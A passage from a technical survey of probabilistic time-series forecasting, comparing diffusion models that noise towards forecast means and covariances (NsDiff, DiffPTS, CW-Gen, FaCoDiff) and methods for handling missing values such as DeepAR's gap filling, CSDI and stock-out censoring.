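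|---|---|---|---|
| TimeDiff | Network input | Zero | Identity |
| TSDiff | Guidance | Zero | Identity |
| TMDM | Network input and starting noise | Forecast mean | Identity |
| NsDiff and DiffPTS | Network input and starting noise | Forecast mean | A separate variance for each value |
| CW-Gen | Network input and starting noise | Forecast mean | Full matrix across series at each time step |
| FaCoDiff | Network input and starting noise | Forecast mean | Low-rank matrix plus a diagonal at each time step |

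The starting point matters because many of these chains are short. DiffPTS uses 20 steps, and its noisiest training arrays still have a signal share of 0.90, compared with 0.075 for TimeGrad. Suppose the forecast mean is 2. If the noising moved the data towards zero, the noisiest training values would centre on 1.8, but a sampler using standard noise would start around 0, where the network has had little training. Noising towards an accurate forecast keeps the centre at 2 at every noise level, and the spread also stays correct if the variances are right.

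A poor forecast could make the starting point worse. *Conditionally Whitened Generative Models*, which introduces CW-Gen, gives a sufficient condition for the new starting distribution to be at least as close to the truth, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as standard noise. For $n$ values with true mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma$, and estimates marked with hats, it is

$$\frac{\|\boldsymbol\mu-\hat{\boldsymbol\mu}\|^2+\|\boldsymbol\Sigma-\hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}\|_*}{\lambda_{\min}}+\sqrt n\,\|\boldsymbol\Sigma-\hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}\|_F\le\|\boldsymbol\mu\|^2.$$

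$\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}$, $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The left side grows with the estimation errors, especially when some combination of series has a tiny estimated variance. The right side is large when the series move far from zero, as trending series do.

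### Means and variances: TMDM, NsDiff and DiffPTS

TMDM, from 2024, starts from a transformer's forecast with a variance of 1 for every value, according to *Effective Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Fourier Adaptive Noise-Separated Diffusion*. This variance suits standardized series whose forecast errors are about as large as the series' own variation, but it is much too large for series that are easy to predict. In tests by Li and colleagues, replacing TMDM's paths with their average would have improved its CRPS on four of the five data sets with more than 100 series. On electricity, TMDM's CRPS was 0.450, while the average of its paths had an absolute error of 0.349, which is equal to its CRPS as a point forecast.

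*Non-stationary Diffusion For Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2025) introduces NsDiff, which adds a second network that estimates a variance for each series and time step. NsDiff beat five other models on eight of nine data sets, with the biggest gain on traffic, where the variance changed most. The exception was solar power, where the variance changed little.

NsDiff trains its variance network to predict the variance of the series within a sliding window. But that variance includes predictable movement as well as forecast error. A daily sine wave with an amplitude of 10 has a standard deviation of about 7.1 within a window of whole days, even if the forecast is never wrong. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *DiffPTS* that this target leads NsDiff to overestimate uncertainty.

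They derive a different target from the likelihood bound. Once the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of the starting noise come from trainable networks, some terms of the bound are no longer constant. After dropping weights, as TimeGrad's loss also does, they obtain

$$\big\|\boldsymbol\epsilon-\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta\big\|^2+\frac12\sum_i\Big[\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{v_i}+\log v_i\Big].$$

The second part is the negative log-likelihood of independent Gaussians. DiffPTS therefore learns its variances from forecast errors and trains them together with the denoiser.

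The table gives the CRPS from their tests, with a horizon of 192 steps (32 for influenza). "Gaussian only" means DiffPTS without denoising, so each value is an independent draw from its Gaussian.

| Data | TimeGrad | TMDM | NsDiff | Gaussian only | DiffPTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0.293 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| Electricity | 0.397 | 0.461 | 0.290 | 0.245 | 0.218 |
| Traffic | 0.407 | 0.557 | 0.378 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
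| Exchange rates | 0.826 | 0.336 | 0.324 | 0.346 | 0.275 |
| Hourly transformer readings | 0.606 | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.437 | 0.374 |
| Influenza cases | 1.140 | 0.967 | 0.806 | 0.888 | 0.731 |

A model that generates the whole window can be less accurate than an autoregressive one. TimeGrad beat TMDM on solar power, electricity and traffic, the three data sets with the most series, but its forecasts were very poor on the other three in the table.

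On those three large data sets, independent Gaussians with well-trained variances beat NsDiff, and denoising lowered the CRPS by another 3% to 11%. Denoising helped more on the smaller data sets. But the main results use only the CRPS and squared error, so we can't tell from them whether denoising gave the forecasts useful dependence.

### A full covariance across series: CW-Gen

CW-Gen estimates a full $D\times D$ covariance matrix for each future time step and uses it to whiten the forecast errors before diffusion:

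$$\mathbf z_h=\hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}_h^{-1/2}(\mathbf y_h-\hat{\boldsymbol\mu}_h).$$

If two series have errors with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, whitening turns errors of 1 and 1 into 0.75 and 0.75. It turns errors of 1 and −1 into 2.24 and −2.24, because that pair is much less likely under the correlation. The diffusion model then only has to learn what the mean and covariance don't capture, and reversing the whitening restores the correlation in the samples.

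The whitening can be added to existing models. *Conditionally Whitened Generative Models* tested it on six of them, with five data sets of 7 to 137 series and four metrics, and the whitened version did better in 105 of 120 comparisons. Much of the benefit probably comes from estimating the mean and variances. On hourly transformer readings, whitening reduced TimeDiff's CRPS from 0.787 to 0.505. It raised the CRPS of NsDiff, which already estimated the mean and variances, from 0.407 to 0.431, though NsDiff's correlations between series improved slightly.

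CW-Gen also learns its covariance from sliding windows of the data, so it has the same weakness as NsDiff's variances. The output of two solar plants rises and falls together every day, which produces a high covariance within the window even if their forecast errors are unrelated. The full matrices also take a lot of memory. In a test by Li and colleagues with 1,000 series, the whitened NsDiff needed about 15 gigabytes of graphics memory.

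### FaCoDiff: correlated noise with fixed variances

FaCoDiff, which Li and colleagues presented in November 2026, replaces the full matrix with eight shared factors plus independent noise, the same low-rank form as in DeepVAR. A transformer forecasts the mean, and other networks estimate a variance $v_i$ for each value and a vector of factor strengths $\mathbf f_i$ for each series.

Simply adding shared factors to existing noise would increase every variance. FaCoDiff therefore shrinks the independent part to

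$$d_i=\frac{v_i}{1+\|\mathbf f_i\|^2}$$

and sets the covariance between series $i$ and $j$ to $\sqrt{d_id_j}\;\mathbf f_i^\top\mathbf f_j$. The variance of series $i$ is then $d_i(1+\|\mathbf f_i\|^2)=v_i$, whatever the factors are. In the earlier example of 100 series with standard deviation 10 and correlation 0.1, one factor with strength 1/3 is enough. The independent part falls from 100 to 90 and the factor supplies the other 10. Without the adjustment, each variance would rise to 111. Like the diffusion copula of Huk and colleagues, this lets the modeller change the dependence separately from the marginals, though FaCoDiff fixes only the variances of the noise, and the denoiser can still alter the final marginals.

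FaCoDiff fits the variances and factors to forecast errors by maximizing Gaussian log-likelihood. The factors can also shift the forecast mean and multiply each variance by a number between about 0.5 and 2. FaCoDiff needs only $8\times8$ matrix calculations for each time step, and with 1,000 series it used 1/28 as much memory as the whitened NsDiff.

Correlated starting noise is important in FaCoDiff because the chain has only 20 steps and the signal share never falls below 0.95. Suppose the errors of two series have a correlation of 0.8, but the noise is independent. At the noisiest level, the training arrays have a correlation of 0.72, while the sampler starts from arrays with a correlation of 0. Because the denoiser is trained to make only small corrections, even a perfect one would produce samples with a correlation of about 0.34.

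An experiment with artificial data supports this. Li and colleagues simulated 32 series whose correlations switched between two patterns, depending on a signal visible in the history, and compared the forecast covariances with the true ones. With independent noise, the typical error was 0.170, roughly that of a forecast with no correlations. With correlated noise, it was 0.105, though this varied a lot between runs. The energy score improved by only 0.25%, another example of how weakly it can respond to errors in dependence.

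### How FaCoDiff did on nine data sets

Li and colleagues tested FaCoDiff on nine data sets with 7 to 1,214 series. FaCoDiff had the lowest variogram score on eight of them, although its lead on hourly transformer readings was far smaller than the spread between runs. On weather data, TMDM had the best average on all six metrics. NsDiff had a slightly lower energy score than FaCoDiff on the two largest data sets, London electricity and taxi trips. The table shows three of the nine data sets, with the whitened version of NsDiff representing CW-Gen.

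| Model | Solar: CRPS | Solar: variogram | Traffic: CRPS | Traffic: variogram | Weather: CRPS | Weather: variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVAR | 0.504 | 0.161 | 0.614 | 0.246 | 0.354 | 0.163 |
| TMDM | 0.357 | 0.675 | 0.563 | 0.670 | 0.210 | 0.079 |
| NsDiff | 0.314 | 0.465 | 0.376 | 0.294 | 0.241 | 0.094 |
| Whitened NsDiff | 0.312 | 0.238 | – | – | 0.320 | 0.136 |
| DiffPTS | 0.345 | 0.335 | 0.278 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.083 |
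| FaCoDiff | 0.185 | 0.056 | 0.246 | 0.107 | 0.215 | 0.084 |

The solar result for DiffPTS may be unreliable. Ye and colleagues, who developed DiffPTS, report a CRPS of 0.173 on solar power, which is half the 0.345 in this table and slightly better than FaCoDiff's 0.185. The two papers report nearly the same DiffPTS scores for electricity and traffic, so there was probably an error in one of the solar runs.

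On solar power, DeepVAR has the worst CRPS but the second-best variogram score, much better than those of TMDM and NsDiff. Its variogram score is also better than theirs on the other four data sets with more than 100 series, though only by about 1% over NsDiff on London electricity and taxi trips. The variogram score depends on the gaps between series, and wide independent noise makes those gaps too large. If two plants have the same expected output and independent errors with standard deviation 1, the average gap in the samples is 1.13, compared with 0.50 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At night, when every plant produces nothing, the true gap is 0.

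A better variogram score doesn't prove that the correlations are better, because narrower variances also shrink the differences between pairs of values that the score measures. Li and colleagues trained versions of FaCoDiff on solar power data to separate the effects of variance and correlation. Aggregate CRPS is the CRPS of the sum of all the standardized series at each time step.

| Version | CRPS | Variogram score | Aggregate CRPS |
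|---|---|---|---|
| NsDiff | 0.314 | 0.465 | – |
| Independent noise, no factor corrections to mean or variance | 0.198 | 0.070 | 0.222 |
| Independent noise, with corrections | 0.191 | 0.064 | 0.217 |
| Correlated noise, no corrections | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.178 |
| Correlated noise, with corrections (FaCoDiff) | 0.185 | 0.056 | 0.169 |
| The same Gaussian, without diffusion | 0.192 | 0.054 | – |

FaCoDiff had nearly all of its lead over NsDiff on the variogram score even with independent noise, so the lead came mostly from better means and variances. Correlated noise hardly changed the CRPS, but it reduced the aggregate CRPS by 20% to 22% on solar power and by 2% to 7% on weather. It would therefore help anyone forecasting total solar output.

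The last row shows results without diffusion. Li and colleagues trained the same networks for the mean, variances and factors, and sampled directly from the resulting Gaussian. On solar power, the Gaussian had a slightly better variogram score than FaCoDiff and FaCoDiff had a 3% better CRPS, but both differences were smaller than the spread between runs. On weather, the denoising clearly helped, lowering the CRPS by 12% and the variogram score by 10%. It would be worth running the Gaussian version on the other seven data sets before taking on the extra computation of the denoising chain.

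### Re-pairing the samples

The most direct evidence of useful dependence between series comes from a shuffling test. Each forecast consists of 100 joint samples, each containing one path per series. Li and colleagues shuffled each series' paths across the samples separately, keeping every path whole over the horizon. This removed only the pairing between series.

| Data | Increase in variogram score | Increase in aggregate CRPS |
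|---|---|---|
| Solar power, 137 series | 22% | 24% |
| Weather, 21 series | 3% | 4% |

The test avoids the problem with the variogram score described above, because shuffling can't change the variances. The small effect on the weather data suggests that the learned dependence between those series mattered much less. Shuffling harmed the forecasts of the version with independent noise less on both data sets, as expected if those forecasts contained less dependence to remove.

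### Joint across series, independent over time

FaCoDiff generates the whole window, but its forecast is not joint over the whole window. It draws the noise for each time step independently, and its denoiser works on each time step separately. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the forecast therefore factorizes over time:

$$p(\mathbf y_1,\dots,\mathbf y_H\mid\text{history})=\prod_{h=1}^{H}p(\mathbf y_h\mid\text{history}).$$

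Unlike the factors in the chain rule, each factor here does not depend on the earlier forecast steps. If a sample has unexpectedly low solar output at noon, its output at one o'clock is no more likely to be low than in any other sample. Suppose the forecast errors in neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.9, which decays geometrically with distance. Even if every hourly distribution is correct, the true standard deviation of the 24-hour total is then about 3.5 times what the forecast implies. FaCoDiff therefore suits questions about many plants at one moment, but not about a day's total or the length of an outage.

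The other whole-window models have to get dependence over time from the denoiser, because their starting noise is independent over time too. A denoiser creates that dependence if its output for one step uses the noisy values at other steps. TSDiff's does, but TSDiff handles one series at a time, so it can't represent dependence across series, which is the opposite of FaCoDiff's limitation. CSDI, a diffusion model designed mainly to fill in missing values, uses attention across both time and series, so it can represent both kinds of dependence. CW-Gen's covariance matrices cover only the series within one step, so dependence over time has to come from whichever denoiser the user combines it with. Li and colleagues adapted the layers of their step-by-step denoiser from NsDiff, so NsDiff may well factorize over time in the same way.

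DeepVAR feeds its samples back into the model, so its forecasts have dependence over time as well as across series. The dependence over time could help it forecast daily totals, but Li and colleagues did not score those. Repeating DeepAR's shuffling test on whole joint samples can show whether a model lacks this dependence. If shuffling doesn't change the spread of the daily totals, the sampled paths had no useful dependence over time.

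## Missing values in the history and in the target

The models described so far start from a complete record of the past, but real records have gaps because sensors fail, tills lose data and products sell out. A gap in the history leaves the network without an input, and a gap in the values to be forecast leaves the training loss without a target.

### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing values by what causes them. The mask $\mathbf m$ is 1 where a value is observed and 0 where it is missing, and it splits the data into an observed part $\mathbf y_{\text{obs}}$ and a missing part $\mathbf y_{\text{mis}}$. The table lists the standard kinds of missingness, with examples from a shop forecasting demand.

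| Kind | Probability of the mask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | $p(\mathbf m)$ | The till loses a day's records |
| Missing at random | $p(\mathbf m\mid\mathbf y_{\text{obs}})$ | Heavy recorded sales yesterday emptied the shelf, so nobody could buy the product today |
| Missing not at random | $p(\mathbf m\mid\mathbf y_{\text{obs}},\mathbf y_{\text{mis}})$ | Today's demand exceeded the stock, so the till recorded only part of it |

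Despite its name, "missing at random" includes gaps that are predictable from the observed data. Wen, Pinson and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Missing Values in Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting*, point out that both scattered gaps and long blocks may or may not be missing at random, depending on whether the missing values themselves influence where the gaps occur.

The distinction matters because the likelihood of a record with gaps is

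$$p(\mathbf y_{\text{obs}},\mathbf m)=\int p(\mathbf y_{\text{obs}},\mathbf y_{\text{mis}})\,p(\mathbf m\mid\mathbf y_{\text{obs}},\mathbf y_{\text{mis}})\,d\mathbf y_{\text{mis}}.$$

If the mask depends only on observed values, its probability moves outside the integral, which leaves $p(\mathbf m\mid\mathbf y_{\text{obs}})\,p(\mathbf y_{\text{obs}})$. The forecasting model appears only in $p(\mathbf y_{\text{obs}})$, so it can be trained by maximizing the density of the observed values, without modeling why the gaps arose. If the mask depends on the missing values, training this way generally gives biased forecasts, however much data there is.

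### Sold-out goods

Suppose a product's daily demand is Gaussian with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the shop stocks exactly what it forecasts. With 100 units in stock, average sales are only 92, because the shop loses the excess demand on busy days. If the shop treats sales as demand, its next forecast is 92. With 92 in stock, average sales fall to 87, and in the next round to 84. Salinas and colleagues warn of this spiral, in which each stock-out lowers the forecast, the next order and the next day's sales. A fixed safety stock of 33 units would nearly stop the decline, and the forecast would settle just below 100. The risk is greatest for goods such as fresh food, of which shops keep little spare stock.

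Treating the sold-out days as missing makes the bias worse. With 100 in stock, only days with demand below 100 remain, and their sales average 84, compared with 92 over all days.

A better approach treats demand on a sold-out day as at least the stock $c$. The likelihood term for that day is then $\Pr(y\ge c)$ instead of the density at the recorded sales. For DeepAR's negative binomial distribution, this is one minus a sum of $c$ terms. The method requires knowing when the shop ran out, which sales records often don't show. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025) provides fresh-food sales data with stock-outs marked, intended for recovering and forecasting the hidden demand.

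### DeepAR fills gaps with its own samples

As mentioned earlier, DeepAR replaces a missing input with a draw from its own forecast and omits the missing value from the loss. If the value at time $t-1$ is missing, the update of the hidden state becomes

$$\tilde y_{t-1}\sim\ell\big(\cdot\mid\theta(\mathbf u_{t-1})\big),\qquad \mathbf u_t=f(\mathbf u_{t-1},\tilde y_{t-1},\mathbf x_t).$$

Salinas and colleagues proposed this rule in an appendix but published no results for it. They explained that gaps in the test period require adjusted metrics, which are hard to compare across studies.

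DeepAR fills gaps with random draws from its own predictive distribution. If every sample path draws its own replacements, the forecast includes uncertainty about the missing values, which a single best guess would leave out. But the draws use only the values before the gap. Suppose a series moves each day by a Gaussian step with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and stood at 100 on Monday and 120 on Wednesday. Given both values, Tuesday's value is Gaussian with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.1. DeepAR would use only Monday's value and draw from a Gaussian with mean 100 and standard deviation 10.

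Long gaps make this much worse. After 25 missing days, the last replacement has a standard deviation of 50, so the next observed value may look like a large jump. That value corrects the level, but the hidden state still depends on the 25 replacement values. If the gap reaches the start of the forecast, the task becomes a longer forecast. With the last 30 days missing, a 7-day forecast needs 37 sampled steps.

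The rule can also weaken the dependence the network learns. In the earlier stand-in model, each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise. A replacement doesn't share the missing value's noise, so it predicts the next observation less accurately. In a long series with gaps of one step, the best coefficient for a replacement is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. If replacements make up a fifth of the inputs, the best single coefficient for all the inputs is about 0.74. An extra input that marks the replacements would let the network learn separate coefficients and keep 0.8 for observed values.

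Missing values also distort the scale factor, which Salinas and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to choose in this case. Consider a product that sells 10 units a day but has records for only half the days. If the program stores the gaps as zeros, the scale is 6 instead of 11, and weighted sampling picks the product's training windows about half as often. Averaging over only the recorded days fixes this if the gaps are unrelated to sales, but not if the missing days are the busiest ones.

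### A deployed system for labour planning

*Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020) describes how Amazon used DeepAR's rule in a system that forecasts attendance at its warehouses, measured as hours worked divided by hours scheduled. Values are often missing because some shifts don't run at weekends and others run only in the holiday season. The system leaves missing values out of the loss, fills them in with values from the current model and gives the network an input that marks them.

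The system also marks suspicious values as missing. Each week it compares the new values with its previous forecast, and treats a value as suspicious if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. In one incident, a building closed for a week and its attendance was recorded as a run of zeros. Keeping the zeros led to a mean absolute error of 0.19 in later forecasts, compared with 0.04 when they were marked as missing.

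This one incident shows the harm of treating a closure as ordinary attendance, but it doesn't show whether DeepAR's rule works better than other ways of filling gaps. The whole system was only 0.18% more accurate than forecasts that staff could override, though it also saved them the manual work.

The filter deletes values because they are surprising, so whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. A threshold that is too strict would remove genuine bad weeks and make the forecasts too narrow. The filter also can't tell a temporary anomaly from a lasting change, so Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues keep the data if the anomaly goes on for too long. Staff must therefore flag long closures by hand.

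### Partly observed vectors in Gaussians and flows

When a model forecasts all the series together, some may be missing at a time step while others are observed. With a multivariate Gaussian, the density of the observed series is easy to get by deleting the missing entries from the mean vector and the matching rows and columns from the covariance matrix.

A normalizing flow has no such rule, as a single coupling layer with two series shows. It leaves the first value unchanged, so $z_1=y_1$, and transforms the second:

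$$z_2=y_2\,e^{s(y_1)}+t(y_1).$$

If $y_2$ is missing, the density of $y_1$ is just the standard Gaussian density $\varphi(y_1)$. If $y_1$ is missing, the program doesn't know which scale and shift to apply to $y_2$. It has to average over all the possibilities:

$$p(y_2)=\int\varphi(y_1)\,\varphi\big(y_2e^{s(y_1)}+t(y_1)\big)\,e^{s(y_1)}\,dy_1.$$

Since $s$ and $t$ are neural networks, this integral generally has no closed form. Replacing $y_1$ with its mean can give a very different answer. Suppose $t$ is zero and $s(y_1)=-y_1/2$. The true density at $y_2=3$ is about 0.018, but setting $y_1$ to its mean of zero gives 0.0044.

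A computer can easily approximate the integral for two series, but needs a clever sampling method when hundreds of series are missing. Stacking layers also removes the easy case, because a layer that leaves $y_2$ unchanged uses its value to transform $y_1$.

Forecasting from a history with gaps raises the problem of filling in the missing series given the observed ones. Suppose two series have forecast errors with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, and the observed one is 1 above its forecast. The missing one should be drawn with mean 0.8 above its forecast and standard deviation 0.6. Drawing it without using the observed series would center it on its forecast, with standard deviation 1. A Gaussian model has a formula for the conditional distribution of the missing series given the observed ones, but a flow generally doesn't.

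### CSDI: learning to restore hidden values

TimeGrad also reads the past with a recurrent network, and *Diffusion Models for Time Series Applications* (2023) notes that missing values can interrupt the computation of its hidden state. Tashiro, Song and colleagues (2021), in *CSDI*, replaced the recurrent network with attention across both time and series. They train the model to restore values that they have deliberately hidden:

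1. Take a window of data and split its observed values into a visible part and a hidden part.
2. Add noise to the hidden values and leave the visible ones clean.
3. Give the network both parts, the mask of visible values, the time stamps and a label for each series. The network then guesses the noise.
4. Compute the loss on the hidden values only.

Writing $\mathbf y_{\text{vis}}$ and $\mathbf m_{\text{vis}}$ for the visible values and their mask, and $\mathbf y_{\text{hid}}^k$ and $\mathbf m_{\text{hid}}$ for the noisy hidden values and theirs, the loss is

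$$\big\|\big(\boldsymbol\epsilon-\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf y_{\text{hid}}^k,k\mid\mathbf y_{\text{vis}},\mathbf m_{\text{vis}})\big)\odot\mathbf m_{\text{hid}}\big\|^2.$$

To fill gaps, the diffusion model conditions on all the observed values, starts with noise in place of the missing ones, and denoises it. To forecast, it treats the whole future as missing. One sample can therefore fill the gaps in the history and forecast the horizon together, without the integral that a flow would need.

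The values hidden during training determine which tasks the network is trained on. Tashiro and colleagues hide a random share of the observed values, between 0% and 100%, when they don't know what the gaps will look like. They can also copy the pattern of gaps from another training window, or mix the two methods. For forecasting, they always hide the horizon.

The network needs an array of fixed shape, so CSDI fills the empty places with zeros. Where training values are genuinely missing, it adds noise to these zeros and leaves them out of the loss. The zeros may still be harmful. *A Diffusion Model for Regular Time Series Generation from Irregular Data* (2025), which turns time series into images, warns that runs of zeros create neighbourhoods that don't occur in real data. In its test, leaving the zeros out of the loss didn't improve the network's estimates for the remaining values.

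### CSDI's results and costs

Tashiro and colleagues tested how well CSDI fills gaps in records from 4,000 intensive-care patients and in air-quality readings from 36 stations in Beijing. About 80% of the hourly patient values were already missing, so they hid some of the observed values for testing. The table shows the CRPS. The Gaussian process is a classical model that treats all the values as jointly Gaussian, and GP-VAE is an earlier neural model.

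| Method | Patients, 10% hidden | Patients, 50% hidden | Patients, 90% hidden | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.489 | 0.581 | 0.942 | 0.301 |
| GP-VAE | 0.574 | 0.774 | 0.998 | 0.397 |
| Diffusion trained without visible values | 0.360 | 0.458 | 0.671 | 0.135 |
| CSDI | 0.238 | 0.330 | 0.522 | 0.108 |

The third row is a diffusion model that uses the observations only during sampling, after adding noise to them. CSDI outperforms it, which supports training with clean observations as input. Modeling dependence between series also helped, since CSDI's CRPS on air quality worsened from 0.108 to 0.162 without attention across series.

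The gains in forecasting were smaller. CSDI's CRPS-sum was less than half TimeGrad's on traffic, at 0.020 against 0.044, and 19% lower on electricity. On solar power, taxi trips and Wikipedia views, the two models scored about the same. CSDI's ordinary CRPS was also lower than GP-Copula's on all five data sets, so its low CRPS-sum didn't come only from errors that cancel when the series are added together. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because the standard forecasting data sets seldom have missing values, which suits recurrent networks.

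CSDI takes 50 denoising steps to produce a sample, and attention across thousands of series requires a lot of computation, so Tashiro and colleagues trained it for forecasting on random subsets of 64 series. With 2,000 series, a given pair appears together in about 0.1% of these subsets, which gives the network few chances to learn how those two series move together.

CSDI's likelihood bound is of little use for comparing models. On the patient data, a different noise schedule raised the bound on the negative log-likelihood from 1.63 to 29.70 but raised the CRPS only from 0.238 to 0.240.

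### Training masks and real gaps

Training on randomly hidden values prepares a model poorly for a sensor that fails for a week, because a randomly hidden value usually has visible neighbours. *Diffusion Transformers for Imputation* (2025) tested on data with consecutive gaps and found that its measure of the shift between training and test data was about 48 times as large with purely random masks as with a mixture of easy and hard ones. *SONATI* (2026), which fills gaps in ocean measurements, got good results with masks that hid both whole variables and whole regions, similar to the gaps in real ocean records.

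Training on masks copied from past gaps can make results worse if the pattern of gaps changes. On the Beijing data, CSDI had a CRPS of 0.113 with masks copied from other training windows, slightly worse than the 0.108 with random masks. Tashiro and colleagues attribute this to different gaps in the training and test months.

Long gaps remain difficult. In *Transformer-based Diffusion models for Hydrological Time Series Probabilistic Imputation and Forecasting*, Bhavsar, Benoit and colleagues (2026) applied CSDI to 75 series from French river sensors. The original model did worse than a Gaussian process, and its samples tended not to reflect the observed values. They added layers that work at several time scales, gave the observations more influence, and trained the model with a combination of random masks and masks that hid future values. The new version beat the Gaussian process at both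 filling gaps and forecasting. The table shows its CRPS on simulated data with longer gaps.

| Length of gap in steps | 50 | 100 | 140 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified CSDI | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| Gaussian process | 0.083 | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.122 |

The modified model's error doubled between 100 and 140 steps, and its lead disappeared. Bhavsar and colleagues suggest that the model relies on values close to the gap. On the river data, its samples also had weaker correlations between stations than the real data and largely missed the negative correlations.

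If a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself, no choice of mask solves the problem. Training can hide only recorded values, so in the shop with 100 units in stock, no hidden value is above 100. *Missing Pattern Recognized Diffusion Imputation Model for Missing Not At Random* (Sim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares errors on artificially hidden and truly missing values in an experiment where the missing values were known. An existing diffusion model had a root mean squared error of 0.230 on the hidden values and 1.209 on the missing ones, so a test on hidden values alone would have understated its error about fivefold.

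Their own model trains a second network to predict which values will be missing, and uses it to steer the samples towards values that would explain the gaps. This reduced the error on the truly missing values to 1.057, which is a useful gain but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

### Filling gaps first or modelling them directly

The simplest approach is to fill the gaps with one program and forecast with another. Its main weakness for probabilistic forecasts is that the second program treats the filled values as observations. If today's value is missing from the earlier series, whose daily steps have a standard deviation of 10, the forecast for tomorrow should have a standard deviation of 14.1. But if the first program fills in today's value with its best guess, the forecast has a standard deviation of 10, and its 90% interval contains the outcome only about 75% of the time.

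Wen, Pinson and colleagues compared this approach with two models of the joint distribution of past and future values. They used seven years of hourly wind-power data from one site and deleted 20% of the values at random. One joint model fits a separate regression for each variable and repeatedly redraws the missing values. The other, which they propose, uses a few latent variables (unobserved random numbers). Given these, the data follow a Student-t distribution, so the missing entries can be left out of the calculation, as with a Gaussian, and the model has to average only over the latent variables. The table shows the CRPS, normalized by the site's capacity.

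| Method | 1 hour ahead | 2 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill, then quantile regression | 7.8 | 10.1 | 11.9 | 1 |
| Fill, then Gaussian forecast | 7.6 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 32 |
| DeepAR | 7.8 | 10.2 | 12.1 | 67 |
| Joint model with separate regressions | 6.9 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 41 |
| Joint model with latent variables | 7.3 | 9.7 | 11.5 | 7 |
| Quantile regression on complete data | 6.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 | – |

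Both joint models beat both versions of filling in the missing values before forecasting. DeepAR did no better than filling in first, which Wen, Pinson and colleagues attribute to its ad hoc treatment of gaps. This can't be confirmed from the table, because they report no DeepAR result on complete data. The model with separate regressions beat the reference model that had complete data, so some of the differences must come from the forecasting models rather than from how they treat gaps.

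In *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested seven ordinary forecasting models on data with 20% to 70% of the values missing. They ran each model directly on the incomplete data and again after a neural network had filled the gaps. The table shows the mean absolute error of two of the models, both transformers, averaged over the different shares of missing values.

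| Data | PatchTST, direct | PatchTST, filled | iTransformer, direct | iTransformer, filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area traffic | 0.129 | 0.139 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| Los Angeles traffic | 0.313 | 0.306 | 0.273 | 0.290 |
| Hourly transformer readings | 0.324 | 0.386 | 0.342 | 0.419 |
| Electricity | 0.036 | 0.105 | 0.034 | 0.130 |

Filling in missing values usually made the forecasts worse, and much worse on electricity. On the Los Angeles data, filling lowered the absolute error of six of the seven models but raised the squared error of six. Yang and colleagues also put filling at a disadvantage by training the filling network with only 10% of values missing, which is another mismatch between training masks and real gaps. All the forecasts were point forecasts, so the study provides no evidence about calibration or dependence.

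On air-quality data with real missing values, filling the gaps also raised the absolute error of all 11 models tested, by 6% to 19%. In the same study, CSDI's point forecasts had the largest absolute error among 11 models on six other data sets with artificial gaps.

Training can make a direct forecaster much more robust to missing values. Yang and colleagues' model, CRIB, is trained on two versions of each window, the second with added noise and another 10% of its values hidden. A penalty keeps the network's internal representations of the two versions similar. CRIB's error on the transformer readings rose from 0.220 with 20% of values missing to 0.288 with 70% missing. Without the penalty, it rose from 0.235 to 0.448.

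### Gaps in the test data

Missing outcomes also complicate scoring. If each of 100 series is missing 5% of the time, independently of the others, all 100 are observed at only 0.6% of time steps. The CRPS-sum then has to sum only the series observed at each step, in both the sample paths and the outcome. Scoring only the observed values is fair if the gaps are unrelated to the outcomes, but otherwise it can favour the wrong forecast. In the shop with 100 units in stock, leaving out the sold-out days favours forecasts that are too low.

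Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues warn that filling gaps in the test data usually biases the evaluation towards whichever forecaster most resembles the filling method.

Published comparisons mostly avoid these difficulties. The standard benchmarks are nearly complete, and *Merlin* (2025) notes that studies of missing values generally assume complete training data and then delete points at random. The rankings in earlier sections are therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle real gaps. A user can test this by deleting values from past data in the same pattern as the real gaps, for instance a whole week from several neighbouring sensors, and scoring the resulting forecasts.

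## Irregular observation times and forecasts for arbitrary sets of points

The models described so far place every value in a regular grid, with a row for each series and a column for each time step. Many records don't fit such a grid because they are irregularly sampled. In intensive care, a monitor may store a patient's heart rate every five minutes, while a nurse takes the temperature every four hours and a laboratory measures potassium about twice a day. The forecasts needed can be irregular too. For example, a doctor may want to forecast only potassium at 15:00 and heart rate at 14:10.

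### What a grid does to the record

Suppose a program stores the average of each hour's readings in a grid cell. If the heart rate is 80 until 14:50 and then jumps to 140, the cell averages ten readings of 80 and two of 140 to get 90, a rate the patient never had. A potassium test at 14:05 goes into the same hourly column, so the grid no longer shows that the test came 45 minutes before the jump.

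A grid of one-minute cells preserves the observation times, but over 48 hours these three series fill only about 7% of the cells. Real records have many more variables, most of them rarely measured. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Irregularly Sampled Time Series with Missing Values* (Yalavarthi, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) uses three collections of intensive-care records, with times rounded to a different interval in each. The table shows how many cells a 48-hour grid would need for each collection and how many of them the fullest record fills.

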